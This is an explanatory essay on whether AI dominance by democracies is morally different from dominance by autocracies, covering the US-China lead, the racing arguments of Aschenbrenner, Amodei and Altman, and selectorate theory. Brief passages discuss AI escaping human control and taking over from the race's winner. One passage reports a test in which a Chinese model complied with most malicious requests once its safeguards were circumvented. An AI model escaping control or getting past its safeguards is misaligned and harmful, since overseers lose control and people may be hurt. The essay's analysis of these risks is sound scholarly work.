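# Whether AI dominance by democracies is morally different from dominance by autocracies

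## What do dominance, democracy and autocracy mean here?

Whether dominance in artificial intelligence (AI) by democracies differs morally from dominance by autocracies is a question in political philosophy and the ethics of international relations. It has become practical because American officials and AI companies describe AI development as a contest between political systems, chiefly those of the United States and China. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the leading American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building the most powerful systems first. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) urges the United States and its allies to secure a "commanding" lead over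 China, warning that an autocracy with the most advanced AI would strengthen repression around the world. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would gain from the restrictions it recommends on them, so its claims need the same scrutiny as those of a government with a stake in the outcome.

Most people in the world don't live in either country or vote for either government. Any moral difference between the two kinds of dominance has to hold for them too, and it depends on what "dominance" and "democracy" mean.

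### Degrees of superiority

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods and is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used the term decisive strategic advantage for technological and other advantages great enough to permit "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that whoever has such an advantage can take control of others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. A state could have this ability without ever using it. AI dominance is a broader term for a position in which one state or bloc can impose its will on others because of its superior AI. A state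 without a decisive strategic advantage might still dominate a small country that depends on its models and data centers, even if it could not dominate a large rival.

People who argue about an "AI lead" often mean very different degrees of superiority. The smallest is a lead of months, which American companies have over Chinese ones today. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected partners in April 2026, illustrates how such a lead can matter. The model can find weaknesses in software and link them into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A country that gets such a model months before its rival can use that time to repair its own software or break into the rival's.

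A commanding lead would be 12 to 24 months. In Anthropic's description of what this might look like in 2028, China would not match that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030. American AI would run much of the world economy, and the United States would have strong leverage over China in trade and security. China would still have its army, nuclear weapons and its own AI industry.

Nobody has ever had a decisive advantage. The closest case is probably the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945, which lasted only four years, as Drexel (2026) points out in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*. Even during those years, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, so the monopoly fell well short of what Bostrom had in mind. A hypothetical example from AI is a system that could disable every rival's nuclear forces and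 military communications before anyone could respond.

Calendar time is a rough measure of a lead in AI. If AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, progress could speed up enough to turn a few months' head start into an enormous gap in ability. A lead can also be lost to theft. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead functionally illusory if China can steal the models or the methods behind them.

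A moral argument for one degree of superiority does not automatically support a greater one. Suppose a democracy may stay ahead of a hostile autocracy to protect itself. This justifies only as much superiority as protection requires, which might be a lead of months, and not the power to overthrow every government on Earth, including friendly and neutral ones. Similarly, an objection to a greater degree of superiority does not automatically apply to a lesser one. One serious worry about a decisive advantage is lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to reverse. That worry has much less force against a lead of months because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, the countries behind can still resist together and may catch up.

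Anthropic's position is harder to classify. Its paper rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and describes a continuing contest, which suggests only a commanding lead. But in its favorable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, and the growth reinforces itself, because more partners bring more influence, which brings more partners. Anyone who argues for such a lead needs to say where its growth would stop or be ready to defend a decisive advantage too.

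### Democracy and autocracy

An electoral democracy is a state whose citizens choose their rulers in free and fair elections between several parties, with enough freedom of speech and association to make the choice real. A liberal democracy is an electoral democracy that also protects individual rights and has courts and a legislature strong enough to restrain the government between elections. An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Many autocracies hold elections, but their rulers ensure that they win them.

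Democracy and autocracy are matters of degree, and researchers measure them with indices. One of the best known comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem asks several experts on each country many questions, such as how freely opposition parties can operate and whether the government obeys the highest court. A statistical model corrects for experts who grade more harshly than others. V-Dem then combines the answers into scores between 0 and 1. The electoral score covers the conduct of elections, the right to vote, whether elected people actually hold office, and the freedoms of association and expression. Separate scores cover equality before the law and the limits that courts and the legislature set on the government.

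V-Dem sorts countries into types by setting cutoffs on these scales. A country without multiparty elections for its legislature or its chief executive, such as China, is a closed autocracy. A country that holds such elections is an electoral autocracy if they fall short of free and fair, or if its electoral score is 0.5 or lower. Countries above that cutoff are electoral democracies, or liberal democracies if their courts, legislatures and legal protections are strong enough. Two countries with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 can therefore get opposite labels despite hardly differing. V-Dem flags cases where the margin of error crosses a cutoff.

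Countries also move along the scale. Political scientists use the term "backsliding" for the weakening of a democracy's elections, courts, press or legislature, usually by its own elected leaders. V-Dem's scores for the United States have fallen since the mid-2010s. So "a democracy would hold this power" describes a country's position on the scale at a certain date. A high score is also weak evidence of how a state would treat people outside its rule, because almost all of V-Dem's questions concern how it treats the people under its rule.

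### States, blocs and companies

The claim that "democracies must lead in AI" does not specify who would have the power. It could be a single democratic state, whose government answers to one electorate, or the democratic bloc, meaning the United States and allied democracies acting together on AI. It could also be companies with headquarters in democracies, which answer to their owners and the law but which their customers and the wider public cannot vote out.

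Anthropic uses "democracies", "America and its allies" and "American AI" almost interchangeably, although the differences are large. Allied countries make essential parts of the technology. ASML in the Netherlands builds machines for chip production, TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, and Anthropic also credits companies in Japan and South Korea. Yet in Anthropic's favorable scenario, every frontier company is in the United States. Dutch voters would belong to the winning bloc but have no vote over the government with authority over the models. Even American voters, who would have that vote, would have no direct say in what Anthropic, OpenAI or Google decides to build.

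China has a version of the same distinction. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba have their own commercial aims, but the Chinese Communist Party has power over all of them. Dan Wang observes in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution, November 2026) that the heads of Chinese AI labs cannot forget how the state humbled the entrepreneur Jack Ma.

### The competition in late 2026

American companies have the strongest AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. At the end of October, it gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57, and Google's best model 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46, the highest of any open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download or that its developer plans to make downloadable. Anthropic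 has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which is stronger than Opus 5.5.

Users notice less of a difference. On Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in the third week of November with 1,527 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the ranking. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, came 22nd with 1,488. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the Google model in about 56 of 100 comparisons, although these votes reflect taste more than ability.

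The most detailed method for measuring an AI lead in months comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). It uses models' right and wrong answers on a set of tasks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. In April, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, at that point the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own published results implied a gap of about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

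Other estimates fall in a similar range. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading open models from China trailed by 4 to 7 months on cybersecurity tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The British and American institutes tested the newer Kimi K3 together in July, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below the latest frontier models on such tasks. In November, Wang put the gap at six to nine months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, reports a performance gap of around 3 percent, the smallest on record, but a difference of a few percentage points can conceal a lag of many months when the best models all score close to full marks. A gap of roughly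 four to nine months fits most of the evidence on public models. The real gap may be larger, since American companies hold some models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The gap in computing power is much greater. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted its cooling units in satellite images, worked out from these how much power the computers could draw, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were installed. They estimated that the data center has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, and even the top of the range would be only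 an eighth. Epoch AI's data page *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the data center will grow to the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

Comparing just two data centers can mislead, but national estimates also put the United States ahead. Freedom Frequency estimates that it has roughly seven times China's computing capacity, and Parrack estimates about nine times. The gap in chip production is wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Chinese companies make up part of the shortfall with foreign chips, some smuggled and some rented in data centers abroad. They also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic, which has an interest in this explanation, says distillation is how Chinese models have stayed so close. Wang also thinks it is part of the reason.

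The United States is months ahead in the quality of models and years ahead in the machines that run them. Analysts disagree about which matters more. Drexel, who works at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, expects Chinese companies to keep following closely and thinks it unlikely that either country will build a lasting, dominant lead. Parrack believes that computing power will matter more as AI does more of the research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Even if the models were equally good, the United States could put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces. If Parrack is right, the current lead of a few months understates American power, but the United States is still far from a commanding lead, and further from a decisive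 one.

### Better results, legitimacy and striving

"Democratic AI dominance is better" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the others.

One claim is that dominance by democracies would have better results, such as less repression or fewer wars. This claim needs a point of comparison, because a person may be sure that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance and still think both are worse than a world in which nobody dominates.

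Another is a claim about legitimacy, meaning whether the dominant power would have a right to its position over the people subject to it. Treating those people well does not settle that question. Political philosophers use the word "domination" for being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. A kind master still dominates a servant, because the master could stop being kind at any time and the servant could not prevent it.

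A further claim, that it is right to strive for dominance, depends on the chance of success, the dangers along the way and the alternatives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant for the sake of argument that an autocracy with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat. They still reject racing to AGI, because they think the race would make catastrophe more likely and that cooperation is a real option. Someone could also defend striving for democratic dominance without claiming that such dominance is legitimate, and regard it as a wrong that one may commit to prevent a greater one.

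A teacher in Nairobi might expect AI under American control to leave Kenyans freer to speak and organize than AI under Chinese control. She might still deny that the United States has any right to decide such things for Kenya, because she has no vote there and no American court would hear her complaint. She might also want both countries to slow down, because she thinks a race for dominance could end in a war or an accident that would harm Kenyans along with everyone else.

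## What is the case for democratic dominance of AI?

The case for democratic dominance comes mostly from a few essays and policy papers published between 2024 and 2026. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would decide whether democracy survives and that "the United States must win." The next month Altman wrote in the *Washington Post* that there was "no third option" besides the United States and its allies spreading the benefits of AI or authoritarian governments using it to expand their power. That October, Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called an American and allied victory "imperative" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). In January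 2026 Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described at length what autocrats might do with powerful AI, and Anthropic's *2028* followed in May.

Many of these authors stand to gain from what they recommend. The Decoder, an AI news site, mentions Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and critics who accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against regulation, including rules on copyrighted material. The case also has supporters outside the companies. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment report, called on the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. But even this report has links to the companies. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, co-wrote it, and Amodei thanks two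 of Schmidt's three co-authors for comments on a later essay.

An interested author can still be right. Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI far more capable than any person is coming soon.
2. It may give whoever leads in it decisive power over everyone else.
3. Nobody can stop its development, so someone will gain that power.
4. Autocrats would use it to make repression permanent, because AI would free them from depending on human enforcers.
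5. Democracies would use it better.
6. So democracies should get it first.

No single author sets it out this way. Each of them argues for some of the steps and takes others for granted.

### Power that someone will gain

Amodei argues in the most detail that powerful AI could arrive soon. He points to scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. He also describes a feedback loop in which AI writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next AI. In January 2026 he thought that AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most relevant fields might be one or two years away. Anthropic bases its 2028 scenarios on the same expectation, and Altman assumes rapid progress.

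Aschenbrenner argues hardest for the claim about decisive power. His main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defenses, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI could give as large a military advantage as the coalition had. He thinks such a lead would even overcome nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch.

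The Gulf War only partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war did not test whether superior technology can disarm a country that has them. The coalition also stopped short of Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein ruled for another twelve years, so even such a lopsided victory did not give the coalition control of Iraq. Amodei is more tentative than Aschenbrenner, saying only that he is "not totally sure" nuclear deterrence would hold and that the stakes are too high to rely on it.

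Amodei and Aschenbrenner both argue that nobody can stop the technology. Amodei says the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all companies in democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He sees no way to enforce an agreement. Aschenbrenner adds that AI would be harder to limit than nuclear weapons because cheating could bring a greater advantage. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so a cheater who secretly built a few more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a cheater could gain everything. Altman says there is "no third option" but doesn't argue for it.

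Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this reasoning, represent it as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and both end up worse off than if neither had.

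Even if someone will build powerful AI, one side may not dominate, since several countries might have such systems and keep each other in check. Amodei still finds that outcome frightening because the world could split, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, into blocs whose rulers cannot conquer each other but can each crush dissent at home.

If he is right, the purpose of the lead changes. An American lead might protect Americans from China, but it would not by itself protect Chinese people from their own government. To protect them, the United States would have to prevent the Chinese government from having powerful AI at all, or use its superiority to change how that government behaves.

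### Repression without human enforcers

The most distinctive claim in the argument is that AI would make autocracy worse than it has ever been. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people, in Amodei's words, "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be." Machines need not have such limits. Armed drones could follow every citizen. An AI that reads all electronic communications could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. A personal AI assistant with years of information about its user could gradually change that user's opinions.

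Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictatorships did not last forever because soldiers staged coups or the population rebelled, but a ruler whose robotic army and police were programmed to obey perfectly would have no reason to fear either. Anthropic makes the same argument about replacing human enforcers and cites Xinjiang, the region in western China where security agencies use facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring against ethnic minorities.

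None of these sources gives a historical case of reluctant enforcers bringing a government down, but such cases exist. When crowds stormed the parliament in Belgrade in October 2000, most of the police did not fight them, and Slobodan Milošević fell. But when the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the party replaced him, and the army cleared Tiananmen Square anyway. An autocrat with enough willing enforcers can already be extremely repressive, as in Xinjiang, where the state still depends on large numbers of human police. AI threatens to remove the chance that the enforcers will one day change their minds, which matters most for whether the repression ever ends.

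Altman's account of the danger is milder. In a passage reprinted by the technology and security site OODA Loop (2024), he predicts that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would hoard its scientific and medical benefits, force companies to hand over user data, spy on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons. These would be serious harms, but none has to be permanent. They are a much better reason to prefer American leadership than to consider every alternative intolerable.

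The argument that harsh rule at home threatens everyone also depends on the earlier claim that AI could give one country decisive power over the rest. Amodei says openly that his worst case, a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship, comes from "putting these two concerns together." Someone who accepts his account of enforcers but doubts that AI lets one country overpower the others should fear more for people in today's autocracies than for people elsewhere.

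### Why democracies would use it better

Any government could replace reluctant soldiers with obedient machines, as Amodei acknowledges. The case for democratic dominance therefore needs a separate reason to trust democracies.

The most interesting argument for democratic dominance comes from Aschenbrenner. He says he favors democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can notice mistakes, try alternatives and change course, not merely because "our values are better." A dictator with superintelligence could lock in one plan for humanity, including its mistakes. This is a good argument against lock-in by anyone, but a weaker one for democratic dominance, because a world under any single dominant power has fewer independent experiments. Voters are also quicker to notice mistakes that hurt them than mistakes that hurt foreigners.

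Amodei relies on legal safeguards that normally stop a democracy from using its army and intelligence services against its own people. His American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the domestic use of the army. He worries that AI could help leaders get around these safeguards, and he ranks democracies with strong AI as the second most serious danger, behind the Chinese Communist Party but ahead of other autocracies with large data centers. Current Affairs, an American political magazine, accuses him of a "shockingly simplistic" division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. The charge isn't quite fair given that ranking, but it does point to a gap in his argument. Both of his examples protect people inside the United States, and he says little about what would restrain how a democracy treats anyone else.

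Altman and Anthropic do less to defend this step. Altman writes of nations that "don't share our values," and Anthropic says it believes elected governments should be responsible for the rules of AI. Its reason is that the political systems in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the technology's rules and norms. That may be true, but it would be equally true if China led, so it explains why leadership matters without showing that democratic rules would be fair to people who had no part in making them.

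### Stick and carrot

Amodei proposes acting on the conclusion through an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American think tank. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.

Amodei's plan is for the coalition to gain "robust military superiority" and offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the rest would become isolated, and eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would do better to stop competing, take the benefits and avoid a fight with "a superior foe." He hopes this would lead to an "eternal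 1991," named after the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without a rival.

By June 2026, Amodei had changed the terms. *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks coalition members to reject AI-powered repression, adopt safeguards for civil liberties, share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another. He no longer requires members to support promoting democracy, and he says they would keep full authority over their own affairs. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join later if they met the standards. They would still be under pressure to join, since he wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. A poor country that depended on the coalition for medicines and computing power would lose a great deal by refusing its terms.

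The Toda Peace Institute, in *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, objects that Amodei repeatedly compares AI to nuclear weapons but drops the institutional lesson of the nuclear age, leaving universal participation as a distant hope. The objection applies even more to Aschenbrenner, who says an American lead backed by military power is "the only path that's been shown to work." He holds up the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a model, but the United States negotiated it with the Soviet Union when each could already devastate the other and neither had any prospect of dominating the other.

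Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain with China differs from Amodei's. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept nonproliferation and safety norms. This might prevent a war, but it is hard to reconcile with his warning about robotic police. If AI lets the Communist Party make its rule permanent, a promise of noninterference leaves more than a billion people under that rule. In 2024, Amodei wanted democracies to be strong enough to "prevent human rights abuses within authoritarian countries," and he still wants them to contain autocracies and limit such abuses. His plan would protect more people, but it would require democracies to have far more power over those people's governments.

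### Limits that protect citizens

Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. Existing law may not prevent such surveillance. He thinks the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation in public places. This would once have been harmless because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, to stop this.

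Amodei asks for caution with autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, but not a ban, since democracies also need both for defense. His main fear is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In June 2026 he went further and proposed banning fully autonomous weapons within the United States, including in police work. He accepts that there is a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries but sees "no justification for their use against Americans."

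These limits protect a democracy's own citizens. For use abroad, Amodei supports giving AI to the military and intelligence services of the United States and its allies so that they can "match and outclass" autocracies, and he would let those services weaken autocracies from within. His first line covers only domestic surveillance, so American surveillance of every phone call in Kenya would not cross it.

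One reason for treating citizens and foreigners differently is that a government usually has much more power over its own citizens. It can arrest them, and it can keep itself in office by spying on the opposition. But AI dominance would extend that power abroad, and the more complete the dominance, the weaker this reason would become.

Amodei wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and suggests that large-scale surveillance, mass propaganda and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons should, in certain cases, count as crimes against humanity. This rule would give non-citizens some protection if it bound the democratic coalition as well as its enemies. But he describes it mainly as a defense against autocrats, and he doesn't say who would enforce it against a coalition that had become far more powerful than everyone else.

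### Acceptable, necessary or merely useful

People who defend democratic leadership in AI may mean only that democracies do nothing wrong by seeking a lead, or they may mean that democracies must have one because every alternative is catastrophic. Aschenbrenner ("must win"), Altman ("no third option") and Anthropic (democracies "must lead") make the stronger claim. Amodei was more careful in 2024, when he called the entente his "current guess" at the best approach, although he too thought AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate."

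The strong version depends heavily on the claim that nobody can stop the race. If a workable treaty or a stable balance of power is available, democratic dominance isn't necessary, however bad a Chinese victory would be. The weak version can still hold in that case, because a democracy might be entitled to a modest lead for its own defense, provided that seeking it did not wreck the treaty. Evidence about Xinjiang can support the weak version but falls far short of establishing the strong one.

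Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish a self-interested argument for racing from a moral one. In the self-interested version, a country should race because its own security and prosperity depend on winning. In the moral version, it should race because its victory would be much better for the world, counting everyone's interests. They concentrate on the self-interested version because it is less demanding, though they think their objections defeat both. Writers who favor a lead often move between the two. Aschenbrenner, for example, says in a single essay that AI is a matter of American national security and that the survival of freedom is at stake.

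A Chinese official could also make the self-interested argument for AI dominance. The official would say that powerful AI is coming, that it may be decisive, that nobody can stop it, and that losing would leave China at America's mercy. The first three premises apply equally to both countries, so any moral difference between democratic and autocratic dominance has to rest on the claims about how each would use its power.

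### Whether anyone would control the AI

The argument also depends on a premise that the list leaves out, that whoever builds powerful AI first will be able to control it. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark disputed this premise soon after Amodei proposed the entente. His essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024) argues that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He calls the competition a "suicide race," in which both sides lose if either one succeeds, because the AI takes over from the winner as well. If he is right, it makes little difference whether a democracy or an autocracy builds AGI first.

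Tegmark would have each country keep developing "tool AI," which people can control, but forbid AGI until its makers can give numerical safety guarantees, as the makers of jet engines must. He thinks China and the United States would both adopt such standards out of self-interest. He also expects them to end up "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into compliance, which is a problem for other countries because a democracy and an autocracy would then dominate them together.

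His point holds only if disaster is likely enough, and *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates the threshold. Let W be the value of winning with AI that stays under control, D the size of the loss if AI escapes control, and q the probability that it does. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds while the other pauses can expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is greater than zero only if q is less than W/(W + D). The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. Amodei himself has put the risk at 10% or more.

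Above the threshold, neither side gains by breaking a joint pause. But each would still rather build if it expected the other to build, so both need a reliable way to check on the other. Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's doubts about treaties still have force on this point.

Both men accept that AI might escape human control. Amodei considers this a real risk but not inevitable, or even probable from first principles. Their answer to Tegmark is that a lead reduces the danger. Amodei argues that by denying China chips for a few years, democracies would gain a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a two-year lead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe, while a country two months ahead would feel forced to continue. If they are right, q depends on who leads and by how much, whereas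 the calculation treats it as fixed.

Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a test by CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about criminals and terrorists using Chinese models, but they are much weaker evidence that American companies could control a superintelligence, which Tegmark doubts.

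The buffer also helps only if democracies use it to slow down. A company two years ahead of China may be two weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, so it still has a reason to hurry. Amodei recognizes this and wants common legal rules for companies within democracies. He also said in January 2026 that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest regulation and export controls Anthropic proposed, because there was so much money to be made.

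## Which democratic features restrain a dominant power?

The case for democratic dominance assumes that democracies would use their power better than autocracies would. Several democratic features might make this true: competitive elections, separation of powers, independent courts, a free press, freedom to organize and regular changes of leader. Some of these protect only people who can vote or sue, while others can protect anyone if enough citizens are willing to act on that person's behalf.

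### What each feature does, and for whom

Competitive elections let citizens remove rulers who treat them badly, so rulers who want to stay in office try not to. This protects voters and, to some extent, residents without a vote, because they use the same roads and breathe the same air as voters. It does not directly protect people abroad, who have no vote.

Separation of powers forces a head of government to get the agreement of others, such as the legislators who control the budget. This can protect people who have neither a vote nor legal standing, because a legislature can stop a war for any reason. In 1973, for example, the US Congress cut off money for bombing Cambodia. But the bombing had gone on for more than four years by then, and members of Congress answered to Americans who were tired of the war, not to Cambodians.

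Independent courts can overrule a government to protect one unpopular person, which elections rarely do. That person usually needs standing, meaning the right to bring a case, and a law that covers them. In 1990 the US Supreme Court decided that the Fourth Amendment, one of the safeguards Amodei relies on, did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. In 2008 the court let foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention, partly because the United States had complete control of the base. That ruling helps foreigners in American custody, but a country with dominant AI could do great harm to people it never detained, for instance by cutting off the models their hospitals relied on.

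A free press can report harm to anyone, including people who cannot vote, but the reporting helps only if readers care. American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam in March 1968, and the public learned of it only when the journalist Seymour Hersh broke the story in November 1969. A military court convicted one officer, who served about three and a half years of a life sentence, mostly under house arrest.

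Freedom to organize lets citizens campaign, strike or boycott on anyone's behalf, so it can help foreigners who have supporters in the dominant country. Regular changes of leader can end bad policies, and foreigners sometimes benefit, though mostly by luck, because voters seldom change governments for foreigners' sake. New leaders can also break their predecessors' promises. A new president could drop the promise of noninterference that Aschenbrenner wants to offer China, and Chinese citizens would have no say.

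### The people a leader needs

Selectorate theory explains why democratic leaders often treat their own citizens better, without assuming that those leaders are better people. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out the theory, in which every leader wants to stay in office. The selectorate (S) is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as the electorate in a democracy or the party members in a one-party state. The winning coalition (W) is the minimum number of selectorate members whose support the leader needs. Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to the people they choose. They can also provide public goods, such as the rule of law, which benefit everyone in the country.

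Suppose a leader has $1 billion, and spending it all on public goods would give each resident benefits worth $2,000. If the leader needs a coalition of 100 supporters, spending the money on private goods for them would give each $10 million, which they would all prefer. If the leader needs 1,000,000 supporters, each would get only $1,000 in private goods, so public goods are the better way to keep their support. With a budget B and public goods worth v to each person, this is true whenever the coalition's size, W, is greater than B/v, which here is 500,000. Public goods also benefit residents outside the coalition, including people who voted for the opposition.

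The size of the selectorate also matters. Supporters who help a challenger take power cannot be sure that the new leader will keep them. In the model, their chance is W/S, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a coalition of 100 is drawn from 10,000 party members, a defector has a 1% chance. Supporters therefore stay loyal to the leader, who can do less for them and keep more of the money. In a democracy with a coalition of 1,000,000 and an electorate of 2,000,000, the chance is 50%, and the leader has to work much harder to keep their support.

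The model contains only the residents of one country, but foreigners are easy to add. Suppose ten million people abroad depend on this country's AI, and its leader can impose terms that cost them $500 million and add $100 million to the budget. The autocrat's 100 supporters gain $1 million each. If the value of public goods rises in proportion to spending, the democracy's citizens gain $200 each. Imposing the terms makes both leaders more secure, and the foreigners' $500 million loss affects neither leader's prospects. A democratic leader who refused might even lose office to a rival who promised voters the extra $200. The autocrat, whose supporters are afraid to defect, could be either generous or cruel to foreigners with less risk of losing office.

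The result changes if supporters care about foreigners. Suppose each member of the large coalition would give up $250 to avoid profiting in this way. A leader who refused would then gain support, because the terms are worth only $200 to each member. Members of the small coalition would object only if each were willing to give up more than $1 million. A gain that many people share is small for each of them, so even mild concern for foreigners can outweigh it. This is an advantage of democracy for people abroad, but only if citizens find out what their government is doing and don't think the foreigners deserve it.

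Political scientists dispute how well the statistics support selectorate theory, because it is hard to separate the size of a leader's coalition from other aspects of democracy. But *Intervention and Democracy* (Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, 2006) uses the theory's logic to predict that military interventions will do little for democracy in the target country, and will often damage it. A leader who sends troops abroad wants a government there that will adopt policies popular with the leader's supporters at home, and a government that answers to its own voters may refuse. The paper compared what happened after interventions by democracies, autocracies and the United Nations with estimates of how each country's democracy would have developed otherwise, and the results strongly supported its hypotheses. These findings cast doubt on the plan to promote democracy in Amodei's original entente strategy.

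### Peace with whom?

The best evidence that democratic institutions restrain governments abroad is the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely fight one another. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021) calculates that another cause, such as the alliance of many democracies against the Soviet Union, could explain away this finding only if it were 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs of countries. By this measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. Chance or an overlooked factor is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation does not show which part of democracy is responsible for the peace.

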